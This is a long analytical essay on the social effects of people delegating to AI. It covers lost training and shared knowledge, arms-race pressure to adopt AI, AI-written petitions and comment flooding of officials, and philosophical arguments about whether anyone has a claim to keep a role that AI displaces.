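None of this tests Ide's main prediction, because in Ide's model, training can get worse even while every novice keeps a job. A medical practice could likewise keep its trainee post while the trainee spent most of the day checking an AI's notes and hardly ever sat in on a difficult consultation. A test would have to follow young workers and record whom they work with. Ide mentions reports that some graduates are now joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but these are anecdotes.

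### Private answers and public knowledge

Practising professionals also add to what their profession knows. A doctor who works out an unusual case helps the patient, and may mention it to colleagues or write it up. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens when AI helps with individual cases without adding to shared knowledge.

A good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease progresses, and knowledge of the particular case. Each makes the other more useful. When people work on their own problems, their effort gives them an answer and adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI advice about particular cases improves each person's decisions today, but it also gives people a reason to make less effort, so the community learns less.

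Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce this process to a short equation:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe

Here G is the stock of general knowledge this year and G′ is the stock next year. δ is the share of G that goes out of date or is forgotten, e is the average effort people make, and λ is how much each unit of effort adds.

Suppose a community of doctors starts with a stock of 100, loses a tenth of it every year, and adds 10 a year at full effort, so the stock stays at 100. If AI leads the doctors to cut their effort by 10%, they add 9 a year and the stock gradually settles at 90. If they cut their effort by 40%, it settles at 60.

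So far the stock of general knowledge has only shrunk, but it can collapse if people make less effort as it shrinks. They may do so because working hard on a case is less useful to someone with little general knowledge to apply. Suppose that, with AI available, effort stops being worthwhile once the stock falls below 70. If doctors cut their effort by 10%, the stock never falls that far, but if they cut it by 40%, it does after about 14 years. They then stop making any effort, and the stock decays towards zero.

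In the full model, Acemoglu and colleagues show that more accurate AI makes this outcome more likely if effort responds strongly enough. Beyond a certain accuracy, the community ends up with no general knowledge wherever it starts. Better AI advice makes people better off up to a point, beyond which it makes them worse off in the long run. Better ways of sharing what people have learned always help. A policy brief from the MIT Stone Center concludes that there should be a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent limit on how accurate their advice may be.

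Kallel and El Louadi object that the outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which the original paper doesn't estimate. Curiosity, professional norms or an employer's rules might keep people working hard even when they already have a good answer. People might also use the time they save to work on harder problems, and add more to general knowledge than before. If that were the usual pattern, the mechanism would fail.

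The evidence doesn't settle how strongly effort responds. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow fits the model, but Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI raised productivity at first while the specialists gradually lost expertise. This study is closer to the doctor's case, though it concerns individuals' abilities rather than the profession's knowledge.

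The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Mathematics in 2026 is a clear counterexample, since OpenAI's October results are public and some of them answer questions that many researchers had asked. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI produces some general knowledge, and find that the stock of general knowledge then settles above zero. But a proof that nobody reads adds little to what people understand. A better worry for mathematics is that the published literature could keep growing while fewer people can use it.

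In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins criticises another of the model's assumptions, that the people in each period are identical and all make the same choice, and that generations don't overlap. Real communities include older members who pass on what they know, and people who enjoy thinking for its own sake. Suppose one in five doctors in the example above keeps up full effort whatever the others do. Together, these doctors add 2 a year, so the stock can't fall below 20.

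These doctors are hold-outs. Colleagues who delegate to AI can draw on the knowledge that hold-outs maintain, without helping to maintain it. This may be a reason to support hold-outs, apart from their own wish to be needed.

### When everyone else speeds up

People who don't want to use AI may find it hard to keep working without it, because other people's use of AI changes what employers expect. Denton and colleagues suggest that rising expectations about speed and volume can turn AI from a helpful tool into "a practical necessity".

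Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, builds this pressure into a model. Cognitive debt is the reasoning a person has handed to AI and couldn't reproduce or check alone. Someone who produces y, when the average person produces ȳ, gets

u = y − χ max(0, ȳ − y)

The second term is a penalty for falling below average, which could be lower pay, a worse ranking or losing the job. The size of χ sets how severe the penalty is.

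Suppose a lawyer who works without AI produces 1 unit, and χ is 0.25. As long as her colleagues also produce 1, she gets 1. If they start using AI and average 3, she gets 0.5. If they average 5, she gets nothing, even though the quality and amount of her work haven't changed.

In Meng's equilibrium everyone makes the same choice, so everyone produces the average and nobody is penalized. A researcher looking for people who refused AI and earn less might find none, because the threat of lower pay had already led would-be hold-outs to use it. The parents who bought AI to help their children keep up were responding to a similar threat.

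Meng calls this an arms-race externality and describes two others. If many people rely on the same AI systems, they are likely to make the same mistakes at the same time, and each user bears only a small part of that risk. Society is also better able to catch mistakes when more people can still reason without help, but nobody is paid to provide that benefit. Meng therefore concludes that people substitute AI for their own thinking more than is good for them collectively, and proposes taxing that use.

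The arms race is the most relevant of the three to hold-outs, but it isn't always wasteful. If lawyers with AI handle three times as many cases, clients may get help sooner and pay less, and a lawyer who falls behind has lost in ordinary competition. The waste is clearer when people compete for a fixed number of places. If every young mathematician used AI to write three times as many papers, universities would have no more jobs to offer, and hiring committees would have three times as much to read.

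Other parts of the model fit 2026 less well. Meng assumes that AI gets worse as people rely on it more, but AI has improved quickly while its use has spread. Meng also assumes that output is a person's own skill multiplied by the help they get from AI, so someone with no skill produces nothing. But Etingof and Gerovitch report that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human involvement. If so, adopting AI may protect a mathematician's place only briefly, since the university could eventually do without that mathematician too.

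For now, the benchmark mostly affects people who refuse to use AI. Etingof and Gerovitch ask colleagues to respect the choice of "AI-vegan" mathematicians not to use it. A hiring committee that counts papers could respect that choice and still hire someone who had written three times as many.

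## Citizens and officials when others act through AI

Legislators count letters partly because a letter used to take effort to write, much as hiring committees count papers partly because a paper used to take months of work. Someone who writes letters or papers without AI can be outnumbered by people who use it.

Writing to officials is one of four political roles, and each needs something different from other people. A voter needs election staff to count every ballot once. A petitioner, meaning anyone who sends an official a letter, comment or complaint, needs somebody to read it and treat it as a real person's view. People who deliberate, in a citizens' assembly or at a village meeting, need others who listen and might change their own minds. An office-holder needs constituents who bring problems, colleagues who argue back and staff who carry out decisions.

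### Letters that cost nothing to write

Suppose the family doctor spends an evening writing to her state senator about a bill on AI prescribing. The senator's staff have time to read 100 letters a week. Before AI, 80 arrived each week, 60 of them from people who cared deeply about the issue, and staff read them all. Now 400 arrive each week, because writing one with AI takes a minute, and 100 of them come from people who care deeply. Staff pick 100 at random to read.

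The chance that anyone reads her letter has fallen to one in four. Someone who does read it has less reason to think she cares deeply, since only 25% of the writers do, down from 75%. Staff can expect to read 25 letters from people who care deeply, down from 60, even though 40 more such people have written. If the office used AI to summarise all 400 letters, none would go unread, but staff still couldn't tell a letter that took an evening to write from one that took a minute.

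The example assumes that staff can't recognise machine-written mail. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in 2020 with GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's. They describe the results in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They sent 32,398 emails on six issues to about 7,200 US state legislators, some written by students and some by the model. Reply rates differed by only 2% overall, but legislators answered the machine's emails about 4% less often on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

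Legislators treated human-written and machine-written letters nearly alike, but they didn't know that any were machine-written. Kreps and Kriner expect officials to become more sceptical of all mail once they do know. Their experiment didn't test that. It measured replies, which don't show whether a letter influenced a vote.

Officials now know that people use AI to write to them. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, which summarises reporting by The Guardian, quotes local government lawyers who say that complaints are often ten times longer than before. A Chinese account of the same reporting, 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), adds that a caseworker for one MP thinks people used AI to some degree in about half the emails the office receives. Some public bodies have set word limits or required fixed forms. Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails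 and draft first replies.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attributed to AI, including surges in public comments on British local plans, German environmental reviews and Japan's energy strategy. The researchers don't claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began well before or after ChatGPT's release. Local Government Lawyer reports in *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* that in 87% of the cases, people had AI write the text and then submitted it themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of AI agents working through government websites on their own.

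This evidence shows that officials are under strain and have started to ration their attention, but not how much less weight they give to a letter that somebody wrote alone, which is what the doctor would want to know.

### The air-quality vote in Southern California

The best-known suspected AI campaign is also less clear-cut than it first appeared. In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

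In an investigation reprinted by Government Technology, the Los Angeles Times traced the comments to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant had hired the company and later took credit for the result. The agency's staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied. Two had sent their letters, and three knew nothing about theirs.

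Five replies are too few to estimate how many comments were fake, and the agency drew no firm conclusion. CiviClick's founder denies using AI in this campaign. Insiders thought the comments had influenced the vote, but we don't know whether they decided it. The local gas utility and its allies had also been urging mayors to testify against the rules.

People could fake public opinion long before language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on internet regulation, and one college student had used a script to send seven million of them. That was easy to detect because only 6% of the comments were unique. Language models can word every comment differently, which removes this clue.

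Until September 2026, people could inflate the public count of comments on a US federal rule without writing more letters. Anyone commenting could state how many people the comment represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test in which they raised one count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a rule about research grants when the true number was about 164,000.

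### Letters that inform

American agencies don't have to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), who have both had to answer public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the substance of each distinct argument matters more under the law. If the doctor's letter explains that a draft rule overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, the agency needs only one such letter. Ten thousand others would make hers harder to find but no less true. If her letter only reports how strongly she feels, the others could also make it count for less.

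mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) draws a related line between requests that help other people and contests that one side must lose. mySociety, a British charity, runs a website where people publish their requests for government information. One person's request can save the next person from asking. But when neighbours and developers fight over a building, cheaper letters let both sides send more of them, and neither gains. mySociety warns that volume will become a worse and worse guide to how strongly people feel.

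Better writing doesn't necessarily bring more support. In 2023 the petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before it gave the tool to users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used this delay as a natural experiment, drawing on 1.5 million petitions. Access to the tool made the typical petition longer, by 49%, and more varied in vocabulary, and petitions with these features had tended to do well before the tool arrived. Independent raters also thought the writing was better, but the petitions' outcomes did not change.

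Yet petitions were no more likely to attract ten signatures or a comment. They also became 23% more similar to one another on the researchers' measure. Something similar happened with cover letters, when employers could no longer learn much about an applicant from good writing. But Corpus and colleagues measured the effect of access to the tool, so we can't tell whether people who kept writing their own petitions lost support.

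### People who gain a voice

Unlike many people, the doctor can write a good letter without help. In testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) reported that 22% of Americans surveyed said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. People overstate how active they are, so the true figure is probably about one in seven. Education is one of the most consistent predictors of who takes part in politics.

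The effort that made letters informative also kept people out. Spending an evening on a letter is harder for someone who works nights, cares for a parent or writes poorly in the official language. A senator who treats effort as a sign of concern will underestimate how much these people care. In the example with 400 letters, some of the 40 new writers who care deeply may have cared just as much before AI but had no way to say so.

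But AI may not bring such people in. Corpus and colleagues found that the number of people starting petitions stayed about the same after the tool arrived. Even when making letters easier to write helps someone, it may hurt someone else. After spending hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque, a couple in Kent built Objector, a service that writes objections to planning applications. Other residents without time or legal knowledge can now object in minutes, and applicants have more objections to answer.

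A California law approved in September 2026 is meant to let people use AI for help while preventing a flood of AI-generated submissions. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text, which excludes AI systems from the "members of the public" who may comment at meetings or request records. People may use AI for their own comments, as long as they send about as many as an ordinary person would. They may not knowingly use it to pretend that someone else took part.

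The bill's author, State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, asked in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, "how do I know what really matters to the public anymore?" The law addresses only part of this problem. It might stop one company from sending 20,000 letters in other people's names, but it would still allow 20,000 residents to each ask an AI for one letter. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), civil-liberties groups also objected that officials can't reliably tell who used AI and might have to question people who are entitled to comment anonymously.

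### Sending software to a meeting

A discussion usually needs people to be present, unlike a letter, which can have its effect without its author. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their views and vote on laws for them. In 2024 he and two colleagues reported a test of part of the idea, using Brazilians' opinions about policies from the 2022 presidential election. They found that language models predicted a person's choices better than simply assuming that people agree with everything their side's candidate proposes.

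Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and built an AI agent from each transcript. The agents matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

That is impressive, but it measures people's existing opinions, which deliberation often changes. In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing policy in Dallas. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from about 80% to about 40%. Agents built from interviews with these Republicans the week before might have represented their views accurately and still argued for a policy that many of them were about to abandon.

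Suppose twelve people have seats on a panel about closing a hospital ward, and eleven send AI agents while the twelfth comes in person. If the agents must stick to their owners' views, she can put facts on the record but persuade nobody. If the agents may change position, she could win the vote by persuading them, and their owners would learn afterward that they had supported a closure without hearing the case for it. If the agents have to consult their owners, she might persuade some of the owners, but they would hear her argument only in summary.

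Shareholder meetings already work a little like this. Most votes arrive by proxy before the meeting starts, so a shareholder who attends can question the directors but seldom changes the result.

The panel member may be comparing the software with people who would never have come. Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline, and an agent might represent them better than no one would. AI can also help without replacing any participants. Michael Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people write down their opinions on a political question, and an AI then drafted a statement for the group to criticise. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. They still had to give their opinions and respond to one another's, which is most of what the twelfth panel member came to do.

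### Holding office

Only a person can win a seat in a legislature, but a member can hand much of the work to AI. American congressional offices use AI to sort mail, write speeches and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One staffer pasted a chatbot's answer, with its time stamp, into the public record of a defence bill. For *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through a detection program and found that AI had written 25% of the documents submitted in the latest three months.

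Members have long relied on staff to write speeches, so AI may mostly be replacing the speechwriter. But Decker also found that AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than others, even after accounting for the member's ideology. A colleague who carefully replies to such a speech may be answering an opinion that nobody in the member's office holds.

The pressure to delegate comes partly from constituents. The British MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that AI was necessary because more than 500 emails arrived every week. If constituents' AI makes those emails longer, an MP who insists on reading every one will help fewer people than a colleague who doesn't, and voters may prefer the colleague.

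Another MP, Mark Sewards, has a chatbot that talks to constituents. eWeek's *UK Politician Launches First AI Bot of an MP* cites reports that the chatbot declines to discuss the death penalty or the prime minister. Anyone who wants to argue with Sewards about either subject still has to reach him in person.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think people's political influence comes from the state's need for them, as well as from letters and meetings. Following the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. States have also needed officials and police to carry out orders, and those people could refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, the local authorities decided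 not to use force.

One person's influence can depend on other people's jobs. Suppose a city has 100 tram drivers and needs 70 of them for a usable service. If 40 strike, the service fails. But if software replaces 80 of the drivers, the remaining 20 can all strike and most trams will still run. Each of the 20 has the same job as before, but she has lost her bargaining power because the other 80 were replaced.

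However, people can have political power even if nobody needs their work. Retired people don't work or serve in armies, yet politicians court them because they vote. Being needed also doesn't guarantee power. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait and Qatar, but they can't vote in national elections. Rights, elections and property might therefore protect people even if AI did all the work.

Oil-rich states provide a partial test, because they can pay their bills without taxing their citizens much. Kulveit and colleagues cite such "rentier states" as a warning, and Kuwait is a good example. Its rulers once depended on taxes from merchants, who expected a say in government in return. The political scientist Jill Crystal has argued that when oil money arrived, the merchants largely gave up that say in exchange for a share of the wealth. Kuwait did create an elected assembly in 1963, after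 it had become rich, but its rulers have suspended the assembly several times, most recently in 2024.

Norway already had strong parties, courts and a free press when it found oil in 1969, and it stayed democratic. This suggests that institutions can survive sudden wealth if they are there first. Comparisons across many countries are inconclusive. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but ten years later Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

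Norway is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because the Norwegian state still needs its citizens to staff its hospitals and army, and most of them work and pay tax. Even Kuwait's rulers need human police. No oil state shows what happens when a government can do without both its citizens' money and their obedience. The pensioners are also an imperfect test, because the people who run their countries expect to grow old too.

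Ownership raises a similar problem if people own things only through the state. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depended on the legislature's yearly budget. Shares in residents' own names would have been harder to take away, but the owners would still have needed courts willing to enforce their claims.

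So the argument from dependence is more convincing as a warning that, once nobody needs their work, people would have fewer ways to defend their rights if a government attacked those rights. It fails as a prediction that they will lose them. Someone who keeps her own job can't restore the leverage that other people's jobs used to provide.

### One vote each

A vote is much better protected than a letter. If the doctor's neighbours use AI to write 400 letters, hers may go unread, but they still have only one ballot each. The law sets that limit, and election officials can check it against a list of voters. Her vote counts whether or not anyone finds it interesting or believes it took effort.

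AI can still change how people vote. Many voters already use simpler tools such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which compares a user's answers to a few dozen statements with the parties' answers. People used it more than 20 million times before the 2021 election. Anyone can check its questions and see why it suggests a party, but a conversation with an AI about politics is private and harder to check.

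If every voter followed the same AI, the election would in effect have one voter. If only 20% of voters follow the same recommendation in a two-way race, the other side needs more than 62.5% of the remaining votes to win. If 60% follow it, the other voters can't change the result, though the law still counts their votes equally.

Even good advice can make a group of voters less reliable. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed how a majority can be right more often than its individual members. If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of picking the better of two options, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority picks it more than 99.9% of the time. If they all follow one AI that is right 80% of the time, each voter is more likely to be right, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. It stays at 80% if one voter goes back to judging alone.

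Real voters are far from independent because they watch the same news and listen to the same parties. They also disagree about what they want, and there may be no right answer for an AI to find. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that shared advice doesn't necessarily make everyone decide alike, since people may use different models, ask different questions or get answers suited to their own values. An AI that helped each voter find the candidate closest to their views could make elections more representative.

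People who want to take part in politics with others would still lose something. If most voters privately asked an AI whom to choose, candidates would have less reason to hold public meetings and more reason to write whatever AI systems were likely to pass on. A voter who preferred to question the candidates herself could vote as before, but she might have no meeting to attend.

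## Whether anyone has a claim to be relied on

A voter with no meeting to attend and a doctor with no patients have both lost something they wanted, but that doesn't mean anyone owed it to them. Mill's view of fair competition implies that nobody did. However, some philosophers who share Mill's concern for individual freedom think a society owes its members a decent choice of lives as well as fair competition.

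### Options that depend on other people

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and can't climb out, but has enough food to stay alive. Nobody is threatening or deceiving him. He can decide whether to eat now or later, and whether to scratch his left ear. Raz thinks this man isn't autonomous, because autonomous people partly shape their own lives, and his choices are too trivial for that. So autonomy requires an adequate range of options, as well as the mental abilities to choose between them and freedom from coercion and manipulation.

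Most worthwhile options depend on what other people do. To illustrate this part of Raz's view, Floyd notes in *Raz on practical reason and political morality* that nobody can play chess alone, practise medicine in a society that has no medicine, or pursue literature without a reading public. One person can't supply a reading public, so providing such options is a task for a whole society. Raz's chapter *Right-Based Moralities* concludes that autonomy requires collective goods, and that some fundamental moral duties don't derive from anyone's rights. A government might therefore have a duty to keep a good range of options open even though no citizen could insist on a particular one.

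As Floyd describes it, Raz's duty would require governments to support minority religions, cultures and art forms, sometimes with a disproportionate share of public money.

This still gives the doctor less than she might hope for. The London Review of Books' review of Raz's later book *Ethics in the Public Domain* notes that the range of options needn't be the same for everyone. If people no longer practised medicine but still worked as nurses, teachers and carpenters, the range might still be adequate. Raz would also accept, according to Floyd, that securing valuable options can mean people lose a "much-cherished existing form" of some activity. The old kind of medical practice could be one of the things lost under Raz's own policy.

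### The family farmer

Steven Wall's *Autonomy and Options* describes a man who has organised his life around family farming until market pressure forces family farms out of business. He might have many other jobs open to him, presumably including driving a truck or managing a shop, but he can no longer live the life he chose. Wall, a philosopher, calls an option vital if a person must have it to live the life they have chosen.

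The farmer's past matters because people can't easily swap one long commitment for another. When the farms close, a farmer of 55 loses the work that his skills, debts and friendships depend on, while a student who had vaguely thought of farming loses one possibility among many.

Past commitment perhaps shouldn't count for this much, since people also stay in bad marriages and failing businesses because of what they have already put in. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) argues that Raz never makes clear enough what kind of reasons people create for themselves as they build their lives. But past investment needn't be the farmer's only reason to continue. He may love farming as much as ever, and be better at it than he will ever be at managing a shop.

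Wall also argues that the way an option closes matters less to a person's autonomy than most writers think. Suppose a stranger tells you your car will probably get damaged if you park in a certain spot. You take this for a threat, then learn that the stranger was only warning you about construction work overhead. You still can't safely park there. A threat may be worse in other ways, especially if it comes from a spouse or an employer, but the example makes it harder to dismiss the doctor's loss. Nobody has interfered with her, but she may have lost almost as much control over her life as if a law had closed her practice.

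### From an interest to a claim

According to Wall, the farmer has an interest in keeping his farm because it lets him live on his own terms, which makes his life go better. Wall doesn't conclude that this entitles him to the farm. The farmer has a claim to it only if his interest is important enough to justify imposing duties on other people, whose interests also count.

The distinction is close to Raz's theory of rights. *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute* (Desmond, 2025) explains that, in this theory, a duty must also make a significant difference to the interest behind it. Most people have a strong interest in romantic love, for example, but a right to it would be pointless because affection shown only out of duty isn't what they wanted.

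Wall proposes no method for weighing interests against one another, but mentions two things that strengthen a claim: the difficulty and loss the person would face in giving up the option for another, and the extent to which other people's interests align with the person's own. The doctor's interest adds to her patients' if the closure of her practice leaves them worse off overall, but has to outweigh theirs if they gain from it overall.

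Shared interests can justify duties that a single person's interest can't. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, one pedestrian's interest in safe walkways is too weak to oblige a city to build them, but the interest of all its pedestrians together may be strong enough.

Wall wants people to be honest about the loss even when a claim fails. A community that lets family farms disappear for the sake of cheaper food may be making the right decision, but it is putting its economic interests ahead of the farmer's autonomy, and it shouldn't tell him that he still has all the options he needs. Similarly, a prisoner serving a just sentence has no claim to leave, but he still lacks an adequate range of options.

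So the doctor's interest matters, but whether it ever amounts to a claim depends on who would owe her what.

### Whether patients could have a duty to come

The most direct duty would fall on her patients, who would have to keep coming. In 1988 the legal philosopher Denise Réaume gave a reason to doubt that anyone could have a right to that. She was writing about "participatory goods", which consist of people doing something together, such as a friendship, a team game or a party. Unlike clean air, which benefits each person separately, a party can't be enjoyed alone, so one person's right to a party would have to be a right that other people come and join in.

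Réaume thought duties like that would be too much to ask, and that some of these goods exist only when people take part willingly. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, quotes Réaume's objection that a duty to take a genuine interest in the arts would mean "the compulsion of that which cannot be compelled." Réaume concluded that only groups can have rights to participatory goods, and that these are mainly rights against outsiders. A linguistic minority, for example, might have a right to have the majority respect and maintain arrangements that let it keep using its language, but it would have no right to force reluctant members to speak it.

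The argument from impossibility is the weaker part of this. Marmor points out that parents may have a duty to love their children even though nobody can make them. Morauta (2005), in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, describes Stephen, a tired trumpeter who turns up to improvise with his jazz trio only because he has promised the others and the record label. The session goes as well as usual. A fellow musician could therefore have a right to Stephen's participation without the music suffering.

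Medicine is more like the jazz session than like friendship, because a doctor can cure a patient's rash even if the patient would rather be somewhere else. Teachers teach children who must attend school by law. Courts summon reluctant jurors because a defendant has a right to a jury. So people sometimes have a claim to other people's participation, even without a promise like Stephen's.

But the law sends children to school for their own sake, and it summons jurors to protect defendants who might go to prison. A law that sent patients to a doctor for the doctor's sake would use their illnesses to keep her occupied, which would be morally objectionable even if all her reluctant patients got better.

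The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a worry about equality. If only one citizen had a right that the nation govern itself, that citizen would have a right over other people's lives that those people lacked. Similarly, a doctor with a claim to 600 patients would have a say over their treatment that the patients themselves lacked.

Besides wanting patients to come to her, she may want them to believe that a human doctor's judgment is worth having. That means wanting them to share her values. Marmor thinks a liberal society should almost never impose a duty to share someone else's values, because choosing what to value is a large part of what makes people who they are.

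Morauta suggests a weaker, conditional right that avoids most of these problems. It is a right to take part in something if enough other people choose to. John's right to marry, for example, doesn't mean that anybody has to marry him. The doctor could likewise have a right to treat the patients who still want her. If 600 of them did, and a regulator refused to license any practice without AI, the regulator would need a good reason for keeping them apart. But a conditional right gives her no grounds for complaint when the 401st patient leaves.

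### What keeping a role can cost the people it serves

In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram in breast cancer screening. Suppose a radiologist who has done this for 20 years wants the system to stay as it is. The women would come for screening anyway, so her claim doesn't involve conscripting patients. But they may get worse care if the system doesn't change.

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026, compared the usual reading by two radiologists with AI-supported reading. Software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists also did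 44% fewer readings with AI.

A radiologist's attachment to the old routine can't justify missing those cancers, and few radiologists would say that it could.

But keeping a second reader may harm women less than these figures suggest. The trial didn't test AI together with two readers for every image. A hospital could use the software and keep both radiologists, and women might then lose nothing in accuracy, although the extra readings would cost money and take radiologists' time away from other patients. Finding more cancers also doesn't necessarily prevent more deaths, since some slow-growing cancers would never have caused harm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are a better sign of what screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

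The trial also covered only one task, and a radiologist still looked at every image. We can infer little from it about family doctors, whose patients may value them for reasons other than accuracy. An adult who knows that an AI service is more accurate can still choose the doctor. It is harder to justify making that choice for someone else, such as a child or the thousands of women in a public screening programme.

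Her claim also weakens as the machines improve. A rule that did patients almost no harm in 2024 could lead to some patients' deaths in 2030, even though the doctor would want to keep her role just as much.

### People who want to delegate

People who hand work to AI also have lives they have chosen. Since 2015 an app called Be My Eyes has connected blind people by video with sighted volunteers, who read out labels or check whether a shirt matches a pair of trousers. In 2023 the app added descriptions by AI. The volunteers far outnumber the users, and many sign up because they like to be useful. When a user puts a question to the AI, no volunteer gets to answer it. But a blind person may not want to show a stranger a bank statement, or ask for help for the tenth time that day.

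It would be absurd to tell blind people to keep calling volunteers so that the volunteers can feel needed. Besides saving them an awkward call, AI may let a blind teacher take a job that used to require a sighted assistant, by reading pupils' handwriting and describing their diagrams. The assistant loses some work, but the teacher gains a role that other people rely on.

If teaching is the life the teacher has chosen, the AI has become part of a vital option. The assistant's job may be a vital option too. Wall expects such conflicts, because a society has to leave room for both new and old ways of living, and suspects that no set of options would be adequate for the autonomy of everyone in a modern society.

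Someone who has AI write a thank-you note to save four minutes has less at stake, because they haven't built their life around delegating. But a rule against delegation would have to either burden them and someone with dyslexia who struggles with every note alike, or make people explain their disabilities to an official to get an exemption.

The idea of a vital option also protects whatever people have already built their lives on. In 2026 that still favours many who trained before AI could do their work. By 2046 some people's whole careers may have depended on delegating work to AI, and they could use Wall's argument against bringing the old roles back.

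### Jobs that exist to make people feel useful

Perhaps patients and blind people owe the doctor and the volunteers nothing, and the duty falls on taxpayers instead. Each patient would save $100 a year by leaving the doctor, so a yearly subsidy of slightly more than that would persuade 600 of them to stay. This would cost about $60,000 a year, or only about $10 per taxpayer in a town with 6,000 taxpayers. Patients would still be free to leave.

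Taxpayers might reasonably prefer to spend the money on something else. Floyd argues that this is a problem for Raz in particular. Raz thinks many good things are neither better nor worse than one another, nor exactly equal, so a person who loves opera can reasonably care about opera and ignore other art forms. Floyd concludes that reasonable people, by Raz's own standards, would support fewer of one another's options than Raz says they should.

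The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster raised a more basic difficulty in his essay "Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?" (1988). Elster was writing about governments that guarantee people a job, partly to give them self-respect. People get self-respect from a job partly because somebody wants what they produce. If everybody knows that the government created a job for the sake of the person who does it, the job is no evidence that anyone wanted the work, so a scheme to provide self-respect in this way defeats itself.

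The doctor's subsidy has the same weakness, because her patients would be coming for the money.

Desmond reports two replies by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A guaranteed job may give somebody less self-esteem than a job won on merit, but it surely gives them more than no job. And colleagues mostly judge a person by how well they work, whatever those colleagues think of how the person was hired. Desmond considers the worry about self-esteem "somewhat conjectural", but points to experiments in which preferential hiring lowered people's opinion of themselves and led others to expect them to be incompetent.

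Some more direct evidence favours Kavka. In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least a year. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants gained income, social status and a stronger sense of collective purpose. In a field experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave some people paid work and others the same amount of money without it. Paid work improved psychological wellbeing much more than the money alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

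The two studies suggest that jobs created to give people work can help those who do them. But the Austrian jobs included useful work such as gardening and carpentry, and the refugees had few other ways to spend their days. Neither study shows how people would feel about a job they could see a machine doing better.

### Roles that exist because of rules

Many respected roles exist only because a rule creates them. A judge could decide most criminal trials without a jury, as happens in many countries. Jurors have a role only because the law gives the decision to ordinary citizens. Similarly, the rules of a marathon require people to run a route that a car would cover much faster, and people still consider the winner's effort worthwhile.

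These roles survive Elster's argument because the rules behind them have a purpose beyond making jurors and runners feel good. Legal systems use juries to protect defendants from the state and to give verdicts more legitimacy. Many jurors would rather be at work, but the system still needs them. The rules of a marathon create a contest that runners want to win and other people want to watch. Once the rules exist, the demand for a juror's vote or a runner's performance is real, and self-respect can follow from it.

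Suppose a court told its jurors that a computer would decide the case, and that it was asking for their verdict only because people like to feel useful. The jurors would probably soon stop paying attention. The court would still be required to seat twelve of them, but the defendant would have no reason to care what they thought.

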